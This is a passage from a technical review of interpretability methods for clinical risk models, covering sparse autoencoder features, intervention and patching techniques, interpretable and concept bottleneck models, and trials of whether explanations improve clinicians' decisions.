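Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 pattern labels written by a language model, and their average scores ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. These ratings measure plausibility. The clinicians also compared written explanations for 50 patients. They preferred TI-SAE to integrated gradients for its reasoning about concepts and its usefulness for action, but were almost evenly split on faithfulness. In a further test without the labels, TI-SAE's explanations were no longer clearly better than the alternatives.

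Part of the dictionary's medical coherence also comes from its design. The researchers assigned the variables to ten groups, mostly organ systems, and rewarded patterns that stayed within one group. Removing this grouping and the time windows barely changed faithfulness but reduced the share of coherent patterns from 91.9% to 36.9%. As with an embedding trained on a taxonomy, agreement with the groups shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the network organises its knowledge by organ system.

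### Features with gaps

A feature is usually named after inputs that activate it, so its name doesn't show which similar inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures in language models. They collected texts that activated each feature, generated similar ones and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with very clear meanings, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

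One cause, known as absorption, is particularly relevant to a medical taxonomy. Suppose an SAE has one feature for chronic lung disease and another for COPD. It could activate both for a patient with COPD. But if the direction of the COPD feature already includes the general pattern for lung disease, the SAE can activate only the COPD feature and use another feature in place of the general one. The "chronic lung disease" feature then stays inactive for patients with COPD. Removing it would not change the predictions for these patients, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network does not use the concept of chronic lung disease. The researcher can avoid this error by removing the parent feature and the features for its descendants together.

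### Removing a feature without adding noise

To intervene on a feature, the researcher runs the network up to a chosen layer, changes the feature there, runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the new prediction with the original. The simplest method sets the feature's score to 0 and replaces **h** with the SAE's reconstruction. But the reconstruction is imperfect even when the researcher changes no features. In the earlier example, it moves the activations from (1.9, 1.1) to (1.8, 1.2), so the later layers respond to this error as well as to the missing feature.

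Sainsbury and colleagues remove the error with a correction that they call delta mode:

**h**′ = **h** + (W_dec(**z** ⊙ **m**) + **b**_dec) − (W_dec **z** + **b**_dec)

The vector **m** has a 0 for each feature to remove and a 1 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The formula adds only the difference between two reconstructions to the original vector. Removing the second active feature in the example subtracts 0.9 × (1, 0) and gives (1.0, 1.1). If **m** contains only 1s, **h**′ exactly equals **h**. In their experiments, delta mode made the noise about 86 times smaller.

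The researchers studied warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and raises a test result called the INR. FlatASCEND can generate possible continuations of a patient's record, and its simulated patients tend to have a higher INR after warfarin. The researchers suppressed the features most associated with a high INR and measured the change in this effect. A negative change means the link between warfarin and the INR became weaker, as expected if the network relies on those features. For comparison, they also suppressed random feature sets of the same size.

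| Intervention | INR features | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, delta mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, delta mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled suppression | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

None of the four effects fell outside the range of its random controls. Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive because three of the effects were larger in magnitude than the average random effect. But one of those three, in the first row, strengthened the link with warfarin instead of weakening it. Each experiment also used only 10 to 20 random sets. With ten, the INR features would have the most negative effect of the 11 sets about 9% of the time even if they were no different from random features, so a test with ten controls could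 not have reached the usual 5% threshold. The study therefore does not show that any feature drives the simulated response to warfarin.

Features that are easy to interpret are not much more likely to be useful for steering a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on language models and compared how interpretable each one's features were with how well they steered the model's output. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared among the features that steered best.

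### Activation patching and its approximations

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. For example, a developer could take two copies of a record that differ in only one diagnosis, a benign lung tumour in the first and a malignant one in the second. The developer runs the network on both, saves the activations from the second, and then runs the first again with one saved activation in place of its own. If the predicted risk of death rises most of the way to the second record's, the difference between the tumours affects the prediction through that activation.

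Each activation needs its own run, which is expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If M(a) is the output as a function of the activation a, and patching changes a by δ, the true effect and the estimate are

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

For M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = 2, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network and correct it by adding ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In this example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4, which brings the estimate to the true value of 8. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. The score here is 4/4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the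 estimate.

The correction can fail when a network changes its behaviour abruptly. The bleeding model described earlier had the score s = −4 + x₁ + x₂ + 3 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If x₁ and x₂ are activations and patching raises both from 0 to 1, the true effect is 5. At the starting point, the gradient gives 2 and the curvature is 0, so the corrected estimate is still 2. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version repeats the calculation at points between the starting and patched values, and with five steps it gives 4.4. Clinical networks are often small enough for developers to patch the important activations directly, without the approximation.

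### Warnings about circuits

Some researchers try to identify a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They test it by replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit and checking whether the output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this test can favour the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that did better on the usual faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers.

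The replacements also change the signals that components inside the circuit receive, so a circuit can score well because it still works with unusual signals. In one task with artificially altered circuits, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other inputs, but in 53.4% when they were all zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings that Geng and colleagues selected for further study.

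Setting an SAE feature to 0 is less drastic than setting a whole component to 0, because most features are already 0 for most inputs. But removing one feature can still leave a combination of activations that never occurs in real patients. Patching in values from a similar patient is a useful second test, because those values at least occurred together with the similar patient's other activations.

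### Evidence that a feature drives a prediction

In a convincing study, researchers would choose the feature and the expected direction of its effect using one group of patients, then test them on another. Suppose removing a "chronic lung disease" feature lowers the average predicted risk of lung cancer from 1.2% to 0.7% in patients for whom it is active. They would compare this fall with the effects of removing, say, 999 other features that are active about as often and as strongly. If only four of those produced a fall at least as large, the p-value would be 5/1,000, or 0.005.

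Adding the feature to similar patients who lack it should raise their predicted risk, and removing it should have much less effect on predictions for unrelated diseases. The result should also recur with a dictionary trained from another seed, for the same feature or at least for the group of features that covers the same space. If removing the feature has no effect, the network may still use the concept, because another feature may contain the same information. Researchers would then need to remove both.

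Even a convincing result would be evidence only about what the network has learned, which may include an unsafe pattern like the one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia.

### An experiment on taxonomy-derived embeddings

No published study seems to apply concept vectors, SAEs or activation interventions to a clinical network with taxonomy-derived embeddings. FlatASCEND uses ordinary embeddings for its codes, and TI-SAE's map of organ systems shapes the dictionary but not the networks the dictionary is used to explain.

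The lung cancer models of John and colleagues would be a good place to start. A research team could train the transformer with the Poincaré embedding of SNOMED CT, with the same vectors shuffled among the diagnoses, and with random vectors, using several seeds for each. They would choose some concepts from the taxonomy in advance, such as "chronic disease of respiratory system", and at least one clinical grouping that the taxonomy lacks, such as diseases related to smoking. For each concept, they would train a probe at the input and at every layer, leaving some codes out of its training. Then they would remove the concept's direction from the activations and measure the change in predicted risk, using random directions as controls.

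If the probe recognised the left-out lung diseases only in the network with the real taxonomy, and removing the concept lowered the predicted risk for patients with those diseases, that would be good evidence that the network uses a category it got from SNOMED CT. If the probe and the intervention worked equally well in all three networks, the category must have come from the patient data. If the probe worked only with the real taxonomy and removing the concept did not change the predicted risk, the category would be present in the network but probably unused, and a doctor would be wrong to cite it as a reason for the prediction.

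## Is it better to build an interpretable model, and do explanations help clinicians?

Probes and interventions take a lot of work, and they may still leave a doctor unsure why a network gave a patient a particular risk. A developer could avoid much of that work by choosing a model that people can read directly. Whether this is the better choice depends partly on how much accuracy the developer gives up. It also depends on whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see reasons for a prediction, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

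### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not use an opaque model for serious decisions and then add a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether the next patient is among the other 10%.

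An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS did not use race.

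Rudin also denies that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team correct faults in the data, which improved accuracy much more. In Florida data, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information.

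Another argument for interpretable models is that doctors can see which facts a prediction leaves out. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she smoked for thirty years, but no code in her record shows it. The doctor can see that a readable score has not counted smoking, but cannot tell whether an opaque network has already raised her predicted risk by treating her inhaler prescription as a sign of smoking.

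Rudin proposes a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The argument about faithfulness is less general than it sounds, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, running a network again without the asthma code gives the exact change in that patient's predicted risk, even though this number could not replace the network. Rudin's claim about accuracy also rests partly on her personal experience of never having met a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. It assumes that somebody has already built meaningful inputs, which takes time and medical expertise, and finding the best small model can be computationally hard. Rudin accepts these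 difficulties but considers them less serious than the consequences of using a flawed model in a serious decision.

### Regression on codes and their ancestors

A taxonomy can be built into an interpretable model without any embedding. The simplest design is a logistic regression with an input for each code and another for each category above it:

s = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ γ_g z_g

Here xᵢ is 1 if the record contains code i, and z_g is 1 if it contains any code below category g. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(Σ|βᵢ| + Σ|γ_g|). The penalty sets many weights to exactly 0.

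Suppose "chronic disease of respiratory system" has a weight of 0.6 and COPD has a weight of 0.5. COPD then adds 1.1 to a patient's score. A rare lung disease in the same category adds 0.6, even if the penalty has set its own weight to 0. The model can therefore use data on related diseases to score rare ones, which was the purpose of GRAM. In GRAM's own tests, replacing codes with their parents gave much of the taxonomy's benefit.

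A reader can see the model's whole calculation, including how the score would change if any code were removed. The weights can still be hard to interpret, because when two codes always occur together, the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Nobody can keep 800 nonzero weights in mind either, although each patient's score may involve only a few of them.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so risk can rise slowly with age up to 60 and faster after that. Caruana and colleagues applied this kind of model to pneumonia data, adding terms for some pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The dangerous asthma pattern appeared as its own term, which a doctor could find and remove.

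### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the record, then predicts the risk from those concepts alone. If g is the first part and **w** contains the weights of the second, then

**c** = g(x), s = b + **w** · **c**

Suppose the concepts are chronic lung disease, smoking and heart failure, with weights of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8, and b is −5. For a patient with concept values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is −3.54 and the predicted risk is 2.8%. If the doctor knows that the patient smokes, she can change the smoking value from 0.2 to 1, which raises the predicted risk to 8.8%.

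A doctor can read the concept values and follow the final step. But the first part, g, is usually a deep network, so the doctor cannot see why it gave this patient 0.9 for chronic lung disease.

A taxonomy can supply names and training labels for the concepts. But if a concept is just a category of recorded diagnoses, a program can look it up without a neural network. The design is more useful when the network g has to infer a condition that nobody coded, for instance from drugs and test results.

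### Concept leakage

The concept values can contain more information than their names indicate, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model has one concept, chronic lung disease, with a weight of 20 and b = −20. Two patients have the disease, but one has also been coughing up blood. The network gives that patient a concept value of 0.9 and the other 0.8. A doctor would read both values as "probably has lung disease", yet the predicted risks are 12% and 1.8%. The small difference between the concept values carries information about a symptom that has nothing to do with the concept's name.

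Leakage is most likely when a developer trains both parts together, because training can then adjust the first part to include extra information that helps the second. Training them separately, with the second part learning only from the true concept labels, prevents that adjustment. Accuracy may fall if the list of concepts omits something important.

One way to test for leakage is to round every concept value to 0 or 1, retrain the final step and measure the AUROC again. In the example, both patients would then get the same predicted risk. A large fall in AUROC suggests leakage but does not prove it, because rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a value of 0.6 for a patient who may have undiagnosed COPD.

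In a stricter test, developers shuffle the concept labels among the patients in the training data and retrain both parts together. The shuffled labels contain no medical information, so if the model still predicts the illness well, its concept values must carry other information. Developers can also take patients with identical true concepts and check whether the predicted values still distinguish those who became ill. Differences in severity can also produce this result, so the check works best for precisely defined concepts.

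### Modules for organ systems

*DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a transformer whose parts correspond to the 19 chapters of ICD-9, most of which cover an organ system or a type of disease. If a patient has enough different diagnoses from one chapter, the model adds a summary token for that chapter. An attention mask limits the respiratory token, for example, to respiratory diagnoses. Another module links the diagnoses from successive visits in a graph to represent how disease progresses.

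In one case study, a 59-year-old man was later diagnosed with COPD, heart failure and pneumonia. The respiratory token had attended most to his chronic airway disease and less to short-term problems such as fluid around the lungs. Li and colleagues argue that this mirrors how physicians reason.

A reader can see which diagnoses each chapter's token draws on, and with what attention weights. But the organ systems are not fully separated, because an ordinary transformer alongside these modules lets every code exchange information with every other. After the first layer, the vector for "chronic airway obstruction" may contain information about the heart and about drugs, which the respiratory token then receives. The final prediction also uses a summary of the entire record that bypasses the organ-system tokens. The case study shows attention weights but includes no test of whether removing the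 highlighted diagnoses changes the prediction.

The modules also added little accuracy. For predicting death in MIMIC-III, the AUROC was 0.914 with pretraining but neither module, 0.917 with both modules, and 0.921 when pretraining also included predicting the ICD chapter of hidden diagnoses. In MIMIC-IV, the AUROCs were 0.951, 0.958 and 0.962.

A stricter design would give each module only the codes from its own chapter, have it output a single number, and add up the numbers. A doctor could then see exactly how much the respiratory diagnoses contributed, though not how the respiratory module calculated that contribution. Such a model could not represent an interaction between heart failure and kidney disease unless the developer added a term for that pair.

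### When deep models are more accurate

The most relevant large study is the 2024 comparison by John, Kim and colleagues, which used the same lung cancer task as the later Poincaré models. It also covered dementia and bipolar disorder, in eleven databases from North America, Europe and Asia. Logistic regression and gradient boosting were better calibrated than the ResNet and the transformer, and they generally had higher AUROCs, especially when tested on a different database. Gradient boosting combines too many trees for a person to read, so only the logistic regression results directly support using an interpretable model.

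Other results are similar for tasks that summarise a long record of diagnoses. For example, logistic regression did almost as well as a standard neural network in Sun and colleagues' tests on circulatory diseases.

Deep models have a clearer advantage when a record contains many events in a short time. For example, FlatASCEND's internal activations were clearly better than code counts at predicting death from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, but only slightly better for outpatients. Code counts are a weak baseline because they omit the order of events. Adding inputs such as "lactate rose in the last six hours" to a count-based model might close some of the gap while keeping the model readable.

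Published comparisons often don't establish whether an interpretable model would be better. The main results for DT-BEHRT compare it with six other deep models but no regression or tree-based model, so they cannot show whether its complexity was worthwhile. Rudin's weaker rule would have required a comparison with an interpretable model.

### Can explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

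*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an early large randomised test of explanations. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each case included a chest X-ray. Clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the percentage-point change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%.

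| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it, and explanations barely reduced the harm. Explaining the biased predictions improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could be moderate, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

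Later studies found that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. In three of them, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. In two others, explanations of incorrect advice had the desired effect of reducing clinicians' trust in it.

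The clinician's expertise may partly explain these differences. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised confidence even when the diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the public, and performed best when they saw only the prediction. According to Digital Health Insights, the language model's explanations made no statistically significant difference to physicians' accuracy, but made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation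 can "help an expert and mislead a beginner".

People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so a hospital could ask doctors to record an initial diagnosis before seeing it.

### Do explanations improve accuracy overall?

Thirteen of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. The individual results on trust were just as mixed, although the review's abstract states that explanations increased it. Four studies found an increase, three found a decrease and three found no effect. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

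*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, is more positive and reports benefits in 23 of 34 studies. But most of the studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, or measured agreement with the AI. If a doctor receives a prediction and an explanation together, the prediction may account for the whole improvement.

Two melanoma studies of similar explanations reported different results for accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared predictions with and without explanations among 76 dermatologists and found that the explanations significantly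 improved accuracy.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found one of the largest reported gains in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

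The step-by-step advice was also correct more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the unexplained diagnoses. Radiologists who copied every answer would have gained 5 percentage points of accuracy from this difference alone. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same diagnoses.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model with some built-in interpretability. It estimates the age of a foetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, and it can show the matches. Ten clinicians had an average error of 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its predictions and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, although confidence rose slightly, and some clinicians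 did worse with explanations than without. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a useful effect, but it shows that building explanations into a model does not guarantee that clinicians will benefit.

### Explanations of predictions from health records

Most of these experiments used images, where a doctor can check a highlighted area by looking at it. There is less evidence on lists of influential diagnosis codes, which are a different kind of explanation.

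*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes two studies of British general practitioners who used QCancer, a regression model that estimates cancer risk. In the first, seeing the risk estimate shifted the doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changes brought them closer to clinical guidelines. In the second, adding a chart of the regression weights did not improve the doctors' trust in the advice or their use of it. Because the model is simple, such a chart can be completely faithful to it, so the chart's failure to help was not due to an unfaithful explanation.

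In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, feature-importance scores did not significantly increase adherence to the AI's suggestion. Several participants objected that the highlighted variables were physiologically implausible. If the scores were faithful to the model, those objections might have been useful warnings about it.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians about ordering blood products before surgery. They accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP scores or no explanation. This does not show that their decisions improved, because accepting the advice would be harmful whenever it was wrong.

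*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* did measure correctness. Twenty physicians predicted whether treatment would control lung cancer in real patients, first alone and then with simple regression models and SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65. This is encouraging for simple models, but no group received the predictions without the scores.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether graph paths or distances between concept embeddings improve clinicians' decisions. The evaluations of graph-based explanations described earlier, such as the review of Sun and colleagues' disease paths, measured whether people found the explanations sensible. The clinician ratings of TI-SAE's patterns also did not measure effects on decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer.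 Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with AI but no explanations, and with explained AI. Any improvement in their decisions was slight and not significant.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple trial. They would give every doctor the same predictions, some deliberately wrong, and randomly assign each doctor to see no explanation, a real graph path or a random path of the same length. If real and random paths affected decisions equally, the doctors would be responding to the appearance of a medical argument rather than its content.

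### Is validation more important than explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations cannot reliably show whether an individual prediction is right. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). On this view, a hospital should test a model on its own patients, compare results between groups and keep monitoring the model after deployment. The clinician experiments support part of the argument, since explanations did not reliably protect clinicians against wrong predictions.

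Validation can also miss dangers in a model. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was real, so a test on new records from similar hospitals would have confirmed it. Monitoring could have revealed the danger only after hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home, whereas someone who read the model could object before anyone was harmed.

This is an argument for explanations as a tool for developers and auditors. Unlike a doctor with one patient and a few minutes, they can examine thousands of records, run the model repeatedly and ask a specialist about a strange result. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the equipment rather than the illness, and accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed the problem.

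That may be too optimistic, because Nicolson and colleagues also cite work in which explanations were ineffective at finding such false clues. An additive model lists all its terms, so an auditor can check each one, but with a deep network the auditor sees only the faults that the chosen explanation method reveals. To measure how serious this problem is, researchers could plant a known fault, such as a code that predicts illness only because of how one hospital records it, and count how many developers find it with and without the explanation.
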